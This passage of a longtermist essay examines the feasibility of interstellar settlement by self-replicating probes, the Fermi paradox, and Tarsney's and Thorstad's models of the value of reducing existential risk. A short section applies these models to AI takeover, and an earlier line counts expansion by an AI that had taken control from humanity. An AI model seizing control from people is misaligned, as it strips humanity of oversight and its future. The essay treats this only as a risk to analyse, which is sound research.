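| Cruising speed | Braking engine | Launch mass | Galaxies in reach | Share of affectable universe | Time to power every launch |
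|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 1.5% | 30 minutes |
| 80% | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 10% | 6 hours |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 53% | 2.3 hours |

The last column assumes that all of the swarm's useful power goes into launches. The galaxy counts are lower than Ord's because they include only bright galaxies.

The design's other weak point is that stopping 30 grams from half the speed of light takes a rocket about a million times heavier. That ratio is for the fission engine in the table, which has an exhaust speed of about 4% of light speed. Bailer-Jones describes a more detailed fission design with an exhaust speed of only 1.7% of light speed, which would require the probe to weigh about two billion tonnes instead of 35.

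At 1% of light speed, though, a ship with the same exhaust would need less than a kilogram of fuel per kilogram of ship to stop. A heavy ship could also brake with a magnetic sail, a superconducting loop that pushes against charged particles in space. The loop would be tens or hundreds of kilometres across and weigh tonnes, so a tiny probe could not carry one.

### Lasting for centuries and starting an industry

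Voyager 1 will probably stop working within a few years, after about half a century in space. Today's computer chips would last no longer. If they failed at the 9% a year that Forethought estimates for data centres in orbit, fewer than one in 10^17 would still work after a 425-year trip. A probe would have to keep its parts switched off and stable, or repair them during the trip. A small probe would also have trouble getting power, since starlight is too faint for solar panels and batteries hold too little energy.

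Copying errors are less worrying. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) notes that expansion continues as long as probes copy themselves faster than they fail. To keep errors from building up over the generations, it proposes protecting the integrity of the probes' instructions. Engineers already know how to do this with digital data, but keeping the probe's factory accurate is harder.

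The probe would land on an asteroid, mine it and build solar collectors, then build larger machines. Armstrong and Sandberg defend the 30-gram figure by noting that a one-gram acorn can grow into a large structure that makes more acorns. An acorn, however, starts with soil, air and water. Their upper limit is a 500-tonne replicator from a 1980 design by Robert Freitas, which would need 500 years to copy itself.

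Even if a replicator took 500 years to copy itself, construction would take much less time than travel. After 37 doublings, or 18,500 years, there would be one replicator for each of the Milky Way's 10^11 stars. Sending 500 tonnes at 1% of light speed takes about as much energy as humanity uses in two days, if none is wasted.

The 2025 paper also describes large self-replicating probes as within immediate human capacities. This is hard to accept because nobody has yet built a machine that copies itself from raw rock.

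The next table sorts the steps by how well they are established.

| Step | Demonstrated | Allowed by known physics | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Solar sails in Earth orbit; tens of lasers combined in a laboratory | Around 10% of light speed by fusion rocket or laser | Firing tonnes of probe at 50% or more |
| Dust | Damage to materials from fast ions | Thin shields at up to 20% of light speed | Unshielded flight between galaxies |
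| Braking | Nothing at interstellar speeds | Rockets and magnetic sails for slow, heavy ships | Stopping from 50% or more |
| Endurance | Nearly 50 years of Voyager 1 | Inert storage and error-corrected instructions | Machines that repair themselves for centuries |
| Industry | Living things that copy themselves | Machines that do the same | A complete industry built from an asteroid without help |

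### People and probes

The best-known sceptics' arguments are about sending people. The science-fiction writer Charles Stross has stressed how much energy interstellar travel would take and how much a human body needs to stay alive. In Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *Aurora* (2015), a ship's closed ecosystem slowly breaks down over generations, and the passengers then find that they cannot live on the world they reach.

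Energy is a weaker objection than life support, at least for a civilisation with a Dyson swarm. A ship as heavy as the ten-million-tonne Stanford torus would need 4.5 × 10^24 joules to reach 10% of light speed. That is about 12,000 years of humanity's present power use, but only a hundredth of a second of the Sun's output. Abundant energy doesn't weaken Robinson's objection about life support in the same way. Biosphere 2 needed extra oxygen within two years, and even at that speed a ship would have to keep its passengers alive for more than forty years without resupply.

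Recent work mostly agrees that settling other stars is hard mainly because it involves sending people. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) compares ways of outliving the Sun and rates migration to another star as two orders of difficulty harder than uncrewed work near home. Migrants might have to survive centuries of frozen sleep, and would then have to transform a planet before living on it. Some work is more hopeful. Centauri Dreams' *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* (2026) mentions the engineer Kevin Parkin's worked examples of people travelling on large laser-driven sails in future centuries.

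An AI-run probe would need no air, food or company, and it could use a bare asteroid. Unsuitable planets could slow settlers down, which astronomers call the "Aurora effect", but Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, thinks this would matter less to self-copying machines. Even if the sceptics are right about crews, as they may well be, settlement could still be possible. But they do show that it depends heavily on AI able to run a whole industry alone, and that most of the settlers would probably be digital minds, unless the machines could raise people at the destination.

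### How much a traveller could reach

Ord works out the limits from the expansion of space. Light that left our location at the Big Bang could eventually reach galaxies that are now 62.9 billion light years away. It has already covered 46.4 billion, which is also the radius of the observable universe. The remaining 16.5 billion is the radius of the affectable universe, which contains less than 5% of the galaxies astronomers can observe today.

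Each year, the reachable radius shrinks by about one light year and roughly three galaxies pass out of reach. In about 150 billion years, each group of galaxies will be cut off from all the others. Anything that travels more than half the present radius can never return or send a signal home. These figures assume that the expansion of space will keep accelerating as the standard model of cosmology predicts, which Ord warns is not settled.

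Speed matters much more for reaching distant galaxies than for reaching nearby stars. A civilisation that never exceeded 1% of light speed could cover at most 1% of the radius reachable at light speed, and therefore a millionth of the volume, but that would still include about 20,000 galaxies. Even if it never left the Milky Way, it would have 10^11 stars instead of one. Armstrong and Sandberg's design is conjectural mostly because of its high speeds, and the case for a future much larger than the solar system doesn't require them.

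### Why no one is visible

If settlement is feasible, other civilisations should have been able to do it too. Their absence is called the Fermi paradox. Armstrong and Sandberg make the paradox harder to explain by including other galaxies. They estimate that civilisations in about 2.6 million galaxies could have reached us by now if they had set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light.

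We may see no signs of other civilisations because settling other stars is impossible, or because no other civilisations exist. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the second explanation is more likely than it seems. People usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying several factors, such as the share of planets on which life begins, using a single best guess for each. This hides the fact that some of the factors are extremely uncertain.

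Suppose the chance that a star produces a civilisation is equally likely to be 10^-9 or 10^-15. The average is 5 × 10^-10, which implies about 50 civilisations among the Milky Way's 10^11 stars. But there is a 50% chance that the lower figure is right, and then the expected number is 0.0001 and the galaxy is almost certainly empty. When Sandberg and colleagues use realistic ranges for the factors involved, they find a substantial chance that there is no other intelligent life in the observable universe. An empty sky is therefore not very surprising, and it is little evidence about whether interstellar travel works.

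In 2021, the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues proposed a different answer, often called the "grabby aliens" model. It assumes that life must pass several very unlikely steps to produce a civilisation. If there are n such steps, the chance of passing them all grows roughly as time to the power n. With six steps, doubling the time available raises the chance 64-fold, so most civilisations should appear late in the universe's history.

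*Optimistic resolution of the Fermi paradox*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that humanity seems to be in the first 1% of civilisations like ours that would ever exist. Expansion could explain why we are so early, because if some civilisations spread and fill the space around them, no new ones can appear there later. We might also not see them until shortly before they reach us, because a civilisation spreading at nearly the speed of light arrives soon after its own light.

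Critics have strongly criticised the assumption about unlikely steps, so Kipping built a simpler model without it. Its only three inputs are how often a galaxy produces something that spreads, how fast it travels, and when the spread could first begin. At 10% of light speed, half the universe would be full by now if as few as one in a million galaxies had ever produced a spreading civilisation. Near light speed, one in a billion would be enough.

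Kipping then asks at what rate spreading civilisations would have to arise to produce the most observers like us. In his model, the share of the universe already filled is 1 − e^(−kλ), where λ is that rate and k depends on the civilisations' speed and the time available. A higher λ means more civilisations but less empty space for new ones, so the number of observers is proportional to λe^(−kλ). This is greatest when others have filled about 63% of the universe. The result gives a reason to expect that figure in our own universe only if one accepts the self-indication assumption, a disputed rule that favours hypotheses under which there are more observers.

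Rivals like these would reduce humanity's share, but probably not to one star. If spreading civilisations arise in one of every million galaxies, about 20,000 of them would start within the affectable universe, and an even split would leave each with a million galaxies. Humans might get less if others had a long head start. Sharing the universe would then reduce the number of stars available to humanity by perhaps four or five powers of ten, while staying in the solar system would reduce it by about 21.

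Perhaps other civilisations have expanded without being noticed. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that a civilisation must first survive until AI can run its industry in space, and may then spread in ways that are hard to see. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued earlier that advanced civilisations might avoid self-copying probes because they are too dangerous. Both ideas are plausible for some civilisations but weaker as general explanations, because a single civilisation that expanded visibly or used such probes despite the danger could fill a galaxy.

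### Two separate probabilities

The first probability is that settlement is possible at all. Endurance, repair and building an industry all depend on machines that can maintain and copy themselves without help, so it would be a mistake to estimate a separate chance for each step and multiply them as if they were independent. A Dyson swarm needs such machines too, so anyone who expects 10^30 lives around the Sun has already accepted the most doubtful part of interstellar settlement. The rest is mainly making a slow trip and stopping at the end of it. If such machines are impossible, both interstellar settlement and the larger totals of lives in the solar system are probably out of reach.

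We see no sign of other civilisations, which should somewhat lower the estimated probability that settling other stars is possible. Suppose someone starts out 80% confident that it is possible, thinks there is a 50% chance that no other civilisation arose near enough to notice, and assumes that any that did arise would be visible if they could spread. Seeing none is then certain if settlement is impossible and 50% likely if it is possible. The updated probability is (0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1), or about 67%. It would be 78% if the chance of being alone were 90%, and 29% if that chance were 10%. The true drop may be smaller, since people could never have evolved in a place that others had already filled.

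The second probability is that civilisation does expand. It has to survive long enough to try, and someone has to want to go. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) treats survival and reproduction as motives that would eventually make interstellar travel necessary. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) gives more reason for doubt, because the benefits must outweigh the costs and risks, and a civilisation might manage to live on around the remains of its own star. The Sun will stay steady for about another five billion years, so the need to leave may not be pressing for a very long time.

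But settling other stars would not require everyone to agree. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a small group could leave for religious or political reasons, or to escape, and that the majority might send probes first to stop them. As energy became cheaper, more groups could afford to go. A civilisation could stay permanently only if it had a government that could always watch everyone able to launch a probe.

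If someone puts the feasibility of interstellar settlement at 67%, survival until then at 50%, and departure at 80%, the chance of expansion is about 27%. The 50% and 80% are only placeholders, but they show why expansion can be much less likely than feasibility. The 27% also includes expansion by an AI that had taken control from humanity, since it could use the same probes. The chance that people, or minds whose lives go well, will settle the stars is therefore lower than the chance that something from Earth will.

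## How expansion and survival combine in Tarsney's two models

A civilisation can use only the stars it reaches before something destroys it, so multiplying separate estimates of the number of stars and the length of survival would be misleading. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, puts both into one equation. He works it out once for a civilisation that spreads to other stars and once for one that never does.

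Tarsney wants to test an objection to longtermism. According to this objection, the far future may matter enormously but have little bearing on what to do now, if nobody can predict how their actions will affect it. Tarsney notes that political and economic experts sometimes forecast little better than chance, and he knows of no data on forecasts of more than a century. He concentrates on the worry that the good effects of an action won't last.

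### Two ways to spend a million dollars

In Tarsney's example, a philanthropic organisation could spend $1 million on public health in poor countries, an option he calls N. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that vitamin A supplements save a life for about $3,000, so $1 million would save about 333 people. Tarsney counts 30 healthy years for each of them, or 10,000 healthy life-years in all. He calls this amount a valon and uses it as his unit of value, so N is worth one valon.

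The alternative, L, is to spend the money on reducing existential risk, for instance through research on new pathogens. L is the better choice if it is worth more than one valon. Tarsney counts only what L achieves after the first thousand years, so he leaves out any good it does for people alive now.

Tarsney estimates the effect of L by imagining that humanity spends all its working time for the next thousand years on surviving that period. He thinks this would raise the chance of survival by at least one percentage point. The million dollars spent on L buys about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of the 10^16 hours that people would work in those thousand years. If every hour contributes equally, L raises the chance of survival by 2 × 10^-12 × 0.01 = 2 × 10^-14.

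Tarsney regards this as far too pessimistic, because the first hours spent on a neglected problem should achieve more than the average hour. The published cost estimates he cites imply values from 6.4 × 10^-14 to 10^-7. He keeps the low figure on purpose because, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, unfavourable assumptions show how longtermism fares against the strongest form of the objection.

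### Events that cancel the effect

Suppose L works, and civilisation survives a thousand years during which it would otherwise have ended. The benefit lasts until an event makes L irrelevant. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that L saved. Or, if L had failed, a new civilisation could have replaced humanity, because another intelligent species evolved on Earth or settlers arrived from elsewhere. In both cases, the world from then on is the same whether or not anyone paid for L. Tarsney calls these "exogenous nullifying events".

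The hazard rate, r, is the expected number of such events per year. When r is small, it nearly equals the annual chance that a civilisation ends or that an earlier gain is cancelled. Tarsney keeps r constant, so the chance that nothing has cancelled L's effect after t years is e^(−rt). At r = 0.01, this chance is 37% after a century and about 1 in 22,000 after a thousand years.

No one knows the value of r. Tarsney thinks that replacement civilisations would appear at a rate of no more than 10^-6 per year, and that catastrophes would happen at a rate of no more than 10^-2 per year. The most pessimistic academic estimate he found came from the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave humanity a 50% chance of surviving the century, which works out at 0.0069 per year. Tarsney also sees no clear reason to rule out a value as low as 10^-20. He therefore does not assume a value for r and asks how low it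 must be for L to beat N.

### The equation with settlement

Tarsney calls his first version the cubic growth model:

**EV(L) = p × ∫ [v_e + v_s × n(s(t − t_l))] × e^(−rt) dt, from t = 0 to t = t_f**

EV(L) is the expected value of L in valons. For each future year, the equation adds the value of life on Earth to the value of life around settled stars, then multiplies the sum by the chance that L still makes a difference. The integral adds up these yearly values, and p scales the total to the share attributable to L.

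| Symbol | Meaning | Tarsney's value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Increase in the chance that civilisation survives the next 1,000 years | 2 × 10^-14 |
| t | Time in years, starting 1,000 years from now | |
| t_f | Time after which L can no longer matter | 10^14 years, when the last stars burn out |
| v_e | Value of civilisation on Earth per year | 6 × 10^5 valons (six billion people) |
| v_s | Value per settled star per year | 3 × 10^4 valons (300 million people) |
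| t_l | Time when interstellar settlement begins | 0 |
| s | Speed of settlement | A tenth of light speed |
| n(x) | Number of stars within x light years of Earth | 2.2 × 10^-5 per cubic light year in the Milky Way, 2.9 × 10^-10 beyond it |
| r | Hazard rate per year | Left open |

Settlers move outwards in all directions at the same speed, so the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time. Inside the Milky Way, the number of settled stars after t years is about 9.2 × 10^-8 × t³. The integral of t³e^(−rt) over all future time is 6/r⁴. With Tarsney's values, other stars therefore contribute about

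**3.3 × 10^-16 ÷ r⁴ valons**

as long as r is high enough that most of the value comes from within the galaxy. If the hazard rate falls by a factor of ten, the value rises by a factor of ten thousand, because civilisation lasts ten times as long and reaches a thousand times as many stars.

The formula equals one valon when r is about 1.35 × 10^-4, or roughly one cancelling event every 7,400 years. This is the break-even rate, below which L beats N. Tarsney thinks the actual rate could plausibly be below that, but doesn't consider this obvious.

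### The equation without settlement

For a civilisation that never settles other stars, Tarsney removes the part of the equation that counts them:

**EV(L) = p × v_e × ∫ e^(−rt) dt, from t = 0 to t = t_f**

Tarsney calls this the steady-state model, because the value produced each year never changes. He also lowers t_f to 500 million years, around the earliest time the brightening Sun might make Earth uninhabitable. Unless r is extremely small, the integral is close to 1/r and L is worth about 1.2 × 10^-8 ÷ r valons.

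| Hazard rate per year | Value of L with settlement (valons) | Value of L without settlement (valons) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 1.23 × 10^-6 | 1.2 × 10^-6 |
| 10^-3 | 3.44 × 10^-4 | 1.2 × 10^-5 |
| 10^-4 | 3.32 | 1.2 × 10^-4 |
| 10^-5 | 3.32 × 10^4 | 1.2 × 10^-3 |
| 10^-6 | 4.74 × 10^7 | 0.012 |
| 10^-8 | 4.49 × 10^11 | 1.19 |
| 10^-10 | 4.37 × 10^19 | 5.85 |

At a hazard rate of 1% per year, settling other stars makes almost no difference, because civilisation usually ends before it has spread far. At 10^-5 per year, settling other stars makes L nearly 30 million times more valuable. Almost all of that value comes within about a million years, so even here the argument doesn't depend on what happens billions of years from now.

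Without settlement, L beats N only if r is below about 1.2 × 10^-8, or fewer than one cancelling event every 83 million years. Tarsney calls this extremely demanding. The chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth might alone exceed this threshold, even if humanity faced no risk of catastrophe. He concludes that it is "significantly harder (though not impossible)" to make the case for interventions like L without interstellar settlement.

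### The steady-state model is mostly about Earth

Tarsney's steady-state model assumes both that civilisation never spreads to other stars and that the value produced each year stays at what six billion people on Earth would produce. The second assumption puts the model much closer to the Earth baseline than to the solar-system baseline. His conclusion is therefore less of a problem for anyone who relies on the solar-system baseline than it first appears.

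Tarsney cautiously assumes that value stays at today's level, but says that the value realised on Earth or in the solar system might one day be many orders of magnitude greater. In a more favourable case, he assumes that the solar system produces 100 times as much value and that $1 million buys a risk reduction of 10^-10. The break-even rate then rises to 0.006 per year, which he thinks even a civilisation on one planet could realistically meet.

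Most of that improvement comes from the assumed effect of the money, which is 5,000 times greater. By itself, the hundredfold increase in value would raise the break-even rate only to 1.2 × 10^-6. But the solar system could hold far more people than a factor of 100 allows for, so the rest of this comparison puts larger populations into the same equation. These are new calculations that keep Tarsney's p of 2 × 10^-14.

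L matches N when the expected future contains 10,000 ÷ (2 × 10^-14) = 5 × 10^17 healthy life-years. Six billion people would take 83 million years to reach that total. Newberry estimated that a solar system full of biological people would hold 2 × 10^19 at a time, and they would reach it in about nine days.

In valons, 2 × 10^19 people produce 2 × 10^15 per year. Multiplying by p gives 40, so

**EV(L) = 40 ÷ r valons**

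At r = 0.01, L is worth 4,000 valons, about three billion times as much as in Tarsney's steady-state model at the same hazard rate. It is also worth far more than in his model with interstellar settlement, because he assumes only 300 million people around each star. At that density, settlers would need about 67 billion stars to match the population of one full solar system, and reaching that many stars at a tenth of light speed would take about 900,000 years.

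### Filling the solar system takes time

The figure of 4,000 assumes that the solar system is already full when Tarsney's clock starts, a thousand years from now. If it fills T years later, civilisation has to survive that long first, and the value becomes

**EV(L) = (40 ÷ r) × e^(−rT) valons**

With a hazard rate of r = 0.01 and a delay of T = 1,000, the value of L falls from 4,000 valons to about 0.2, so the health grant is worth more. With r = 0.001 and the same delay, L is worth about 15,000 valons. A tenfold change in the hazard rate therefore changes the value of L by a factor of about 80,000, far more than in the version without a delay.

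Digital minds would make L more valuable, but its value would still depend heavily on r. Newberry estimates that 1% of the Sun's output could run 2 × 10^23 of them, which gives 400,000 ÷ r valons if each counts as much as a healthy person. With a thousand-year delay, L is worth about 1,800 valons at r = 0.01 and 150 million at r = 0.001.

Tarsney also considers a larger number of digital minds in his model with settlement. He converts Bostrom's figure of 10^25 minds per star into 10^20 valons per year. This looks ten times too low, since 10^25 life-years divided by 10,000 is 10^21. For the Sun alone, the corrected figure gives 2 × 10^7 ÷ r valons before any delay.

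The next table shows the highest hazard rate at which L still beats N, for several populations and delays. The smallest population is the number of people who could live in heavily shielded habitats built from the asteroid belt.

| Who fills the solar system | 1,000-year delay | 10,000-year delay | 100,000-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^15 people | 0.0012 | 0.00027 | 0.000045 |
| 2 × 10^19 people | 0.0085 | 0.0011 | 0.00013 |
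| 2 × 10^23 digital minds | 0.017 | 0.0019 | 0.00021 |
| 10^25 digital minds | 0.021 | 0.0023 | 0.00025 |

Increasing the population ten-thousandfold, from 2 × 10^19 people to 2 × 10^23 digital minds, only about doubles the break-even hazard rate for L. Taking ten times as long to fill the solar system reduces that rate by a factor of about eight or nine, because the chance of surviving the delay falls exponentially with its length, while expected value rises only in proportion to population. Tarsney's apparent slip therefore matters little here. With the uncorrected 10^20 valons, the break-even rate in the last row would be 0.0185 instead of 0.021 after a thousand-year delay.

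Nearly all of these rates are higher than 1.35 × 10^-4, Tarsney's threshold with interstellar settlement. If a civilisation of 2 × 10^19 people took about 93,000 years to fill the solar system, its threshold would fall to the same level. So the case for L can be easier to make for one full solar system than for a galaxy settled as thinly as Tarsney assumes.

This makes the speed of construction more important than it was for the total number of lives. The heat problem in dismantling Mercury could delay construction by 100,000 years, which matters a great deal if something is likely to end civilisation within 10,000 years. But industry growing at 3% a year could reach the size needed for Newberry's digital minds in about 900 years, before the starting point in Tarsney's models.

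### Growth has to outrun the hazard

It is crude to assume that the solar system goes suddenly from empty to full, because the population would produce some value as it grew towards its limit. If it starts at six billion and grows by a fixed percentage each year, the equation gives the following results for an eventual population of 2 × 10^19.

| Growth per year | Years to fill the solar system | Value of L at r = 0.01 | Value of L at r = 0.001 |
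|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 730 | 4 valons | About 20,000 valons |
| 1% | 2,200 | Less than 0.0001 valons | 5,000 valons |

While the population grows at rate g and civilisation faces a hazard rate r, the expected value of each year changes at the rate g − r. If g is greater than r, each year has more expected value than the last until the solar system is full. If g equals r, every year of growth has the same expected value as the first, and the huge final population adds almost nothing because civilisation is so unlikely to survive long enough to reach it.

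Biological people may well fail this test at high hazard rates. The world's population now grows by less than 1% a year. Digital minds could multiply as quickly as machines could build computers for them. They therefore strengthen the argument both by allowing a larger population and by letting it grow sooner.

Arvo Muñoz Morán found a related pattern when he compared ways the future's value might grow. According to *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, an overview of work from the research group Rethink Priorities, reducing existential risk had astronomical value only under cubic and logistic growth. Logistic growth rises quickly and then levels off at a ceiling, as a population filling one solar system would. Cubic growth continues as long as settlers keep finding new stars.

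### What other stars would add

Tarsney's two results are hard to compare directly because his civilisations differ in more than where they live. A fairer comparison gives every settled star the same population as the Sun and uses the same hazard rate in both cases. (A civilisation around one star might face a higher rate, as Tarsney suggests, though he does not estimate how much higher.) The population then cancels out. Within the Milky Way, the value from other stars divided by the value from the solar system is

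**5.5 × 10^-7 ÷ r³**

Other stars would add about 550 times the value of the solar system at r = 0.001, 550,000 times at r = 10^-4, and about 80 billion times at r = 10^-6, allowing for the edge of the galaxy. If each star takes as long to fill after settlers arrive as the Sun does after t = 0, the delay reduces both values by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same.

These figures are too low at high hazard rates because Tarsney spreads the Milky Way's stars evenly through a sphere 260,000 light years across. The real galaxy is a flat disc with the Sun inside it. He acknowledges that his formula leaves out many nearby stars. About ten stars lie within ten light years of Earth, but the formula gives 0.09. Stars near the Sun are packed roughly 180 times more densely than his average, so the multiple at r = 0.001 could be as high as 100,000.

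Tarsney's break-even rate is less sensitive to the density of stars. Because the value depends on r⁴, a hundredfold increase in density would raise the rate only about threefold.

A multiple of 100,000 is still far smaller than the number of stars in the affectable universe, which is at least 10^21. If we expect a cancelling event every thousand years, confinement to the solar system loses far less value than the number of stars suggests, because civilisation would never have reached most of them. But if the hazard rate might be much lower, a single value of r is not enough, because the safest possible futures can account for most of the average.

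### The first thousand years

In 2022, Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry published a critique of an earlier version of Tarsney's paper. They object that his cancelling events begin only after a thousand years. A sceptic who doubts that good effects last is unlikely to accept the assumption that L's effects last that long. They also ask what people would eat if all of humanity devoted itself to survival for a thousand years, a scenario they find odd.

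Tarsney's definition of p answers the objection, because p is the change in the chance of surviving all of the first thousand years. But his estimate of p doesn't depend on r, and stays at 2 × 10^-14 even when he considers a hazard rate of 1% per year. If that rate also applied from now on, civilisation would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a thousand years, even if a grant prevented a catastrophe this decade.

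One way to make the assumptions consistent is to treat p as a reduction in risk soon after the grant, then multiply by e^(−1,000r) to account for the chance of surviving the rest of the millennium. This barely changes Tarsney's threshold with settlement, which falls from 1.35 × 10^-4 to 1.31 × 10^-4. The effect is larger for the solar system, where the break-even rate with 2 × 10^19 people and a further thousand-year delay falls from 0.0085 to 0.0045. Rees's estimate, if it continued indefinitely, would meet the 0.0085 threshold but not the 0.0045 one.

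Friedman and colleagues also point out that an effect can fade without any single event cancelling it. Their example is a donor who teaches political leaders to avoid nuclear war. The lessons work for a while but are forgotten as new leaders take over. For extinction, this fading mostly reduces p, because the training prevents war for fewer years. If the training does prevent a war that would have killed everyone, the benefit of humanity's survival remains after the training is forgotten.

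Fading is a bigger problem for attempts to improve institutions or values, since a later generation can undo the improvement itself. Tarsney similarly suggests that reducing existential risk may do more good than reforming institutions. The lower hazard rate applies to changes that are hard to reverse and would not have happened later anyway.

### When the future is bad

A more serious criticism is that v_s, the value per star, might be negative. Tarsney's main example assumes that settled stars are good places to live. When he later allows for uncertainty, he assumes in a footnote that the average value per star is not negative across the cases where it is below 10^20 valons. Friedman and colleagues think he needs to defend this assumption, since settlers might take factory farming with them or build computers full of suffering minds.

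They compare a future of moderately happy settlers, worth 10^4 valons per star, with a future of miserable digital minds, worth −10^20. They argue that the average would become negative if the second were more than 10^-14 times as likely as the first. On their own figures, the threshold is even lower, at 10^-16. A tiny chance of an enormously bad future can therefore outweigh a likely but modestly good one, as can a tiny chance of an enormously good future.

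Friedman and colleagues don't think this overturns Tarsney's result, since very good futures may still outweigh very bad ones. Tarsney raises the related worry that a large civilisation might survive for a very long time but drift between good and bad conditions, so that its expected value is close to zero. He doubts this because the good and the bad would have to balance almost exactly, though he thinks it deserves investigation.

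Saving civilisation from extinction could still do harm if it were confined to one solar system. If 2 × 10^23 digital minds lived lives as bad as a healthy life is good, the equation would give −400,000 ÷ r valons instead of 400,000 ÷ r. The equation multiplies the size of the population by the value of its lives, so a larger estimate of how many minds the Sun can support does not help determine whether their existence would be good.

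### Applying the model to AI takeover

Tarsney's example needs two changes before it can describe AI takeover. His desired outcome is that an intelligent civilisation exists. An AI that killed everyone and went on building factories might count as one, in which case the takeover would not register as a loss in the equation. The desired outcome has to be instead that people or other minds are living well, and v has to be the difference in value between that future and the one after a takeover.

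This also changes what could cancel the effect. A new species could not easily evolve and replace humanity if an AI already controlled Earth. Friedman and colleagues expect a misaligned superintelligence to be very hard to remove, and they suggest that a civilisation helped by well-aligned AI would be less likely to go extinct. Both would lower r and make preventing a takeover more valuable. Neither has been observed, and a superintelligence might create new dangers as well as reduce old ones.

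They add that AI safety work can matter without succeeding completely. It might make AI systems follow human wishes somewhat better, and so improve v without changing the chance of survival. Tarsney leaves such gains out because his model allows only two outcomes. These gains could be important for AI, since the first systems able to fill the solar system might do so quickly whatever their goals were. Filling it sooner would then raise the value of a good future and the harm of a bad one by the same factor.

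## Whether staying around one star makes extinction likelier

Tarsney suspected that a civilisation around one star faces a higher hazard rate. If so, confinement shortens the civilisation's expected life as well as depriving it of other stars. A shorter expected life makes it less valuable to prevent any one catastrophe, including an AI takeover.

### Why lasting danger lowers the value of safety

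It seems natural that the more danger humanity is in, the more it gains from reducing the danger. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that the opposite is often true. He starts from a model by Ord and Tom Adamczewski, in which every century of civilisation has the same value, v, and the same probability of ending in extinction, r. (Tarsney's r was per year.) The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, and adding up all the centuries gives:

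**value of the future = v × (1 − r) ÷ r**

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4v, the same as four centuries that are certain to happen. At 1%, it is worth 99v.

Suppose a project cuts this century's risk, r, by a fraction f and doesn't change later risks. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v ÷ r, including the value of this century and everything expected after it. The r cancels out, so the project is worth f × v.

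Halving a 20% risk therefore adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 5v, and halving a 1% risk adds half a point to the chance of a future worth 100v. Both gains equal 0.5v, the value of half a century. Removing one percentage point of risk, however, is worth 0.05v when the risk starts at 20% and v when it starts at 1%. There is more risk to remove when risk is high, but if the risk lasts, a future saved this century will probably be lost in a later one.

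Even a permanent reduction in risk may achieve little if it is small. At r = 20%, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only five-ninths of v, but cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45v.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies this to the large totals that longtermists use. Bostrom argued in 2013 that if 10^16 people could still live on Earth over the next billion years, lowering existential risk by 10^-8 would save 10^8 lives in expectation. Thorstad objects that this treats a billion years of risk as one event. To have even a 10^-8 chance of lasting that long, humanity would need a risk of no more than about 1.8 × 10^-6 per century (his paper gives 1.6 × 10^-6). People alive now can influence the risk in their own century but have much less control over the risk in the other ten million centuries.

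The same problem affects the solar-system baseline. Newberry's average future lasts 2.5 billion years, or 25 million centuries, and a 50% chance of surviving that long requires an extinction risk of about 3 × 10^-8 per century. The estimate of 10^27 biological lives falls to 4 × 10^19 when Thorstad adds a constant risk of 20% per century, and to 10^21 when the risk is 1%. These totals are still enormous, but they assume that the solar system is full from the start.

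Removing one danger also does less good when others remain. Thorstad re-examines a plan to spend $250 billion on cutting biological risk by 1%. One of the original estimates put its cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If the total risk from all causes is 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. It rises further, to between $35,000 and $100,000, if the plan lowers biological risk only in this century.

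The same difficulty applies to AI safety. Ord estimated the total existential risk over the next century at one in six, with about 10 percentage points of that coming from AI. If the remaining 7% or so recurred every century, a civilisation that had eliminated the risk from AI would still last only about 14 centuries on average.

### Growth and the time of perils

The value of reducing this century's risk changes if later centuries are worth more than this one. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting that risk by a tenth when a century's value grows in proportion to time, time squared or time cubed.

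| Risk per century | Linear growth | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5v | 4.5v | 60.5v |
| 2% | 5v | 495v | 73,505v |
| 0.2% | 50v | 49,950v | 7.5 × 10^7 v |

Faster growth makes safety more valuable, but it also makes lasting risk more damaging, because more of the value lies in centuries that a risky civilisation is unlikely to reach.

None of these curves fits one solar system, where growth might be rapid and then stop. Lasting risk then matters most if the solar system fills slowly, as in Tarsney's equation. If risk stays at 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by f is worth about 2 × 10^8 × f × v if Newberry's 2 × 10^19 people arrive after a thousand years, but only about 1.4 × f × v if they arrive after ten thousand.

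Thorstad doubts that people would fill the available space. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will be born if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman. But he accepts that digital minds designed to value expansion might behave differently.

The other escape is the time of perils, the hypothesis that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level and stay there. If the danger lasts N centuries, and V is the value of the safe future after it, the main gain from cutting this century's risk by f is

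**f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × V**

Thorstad again takes a 20% risk and a cut of one-tenth.

| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

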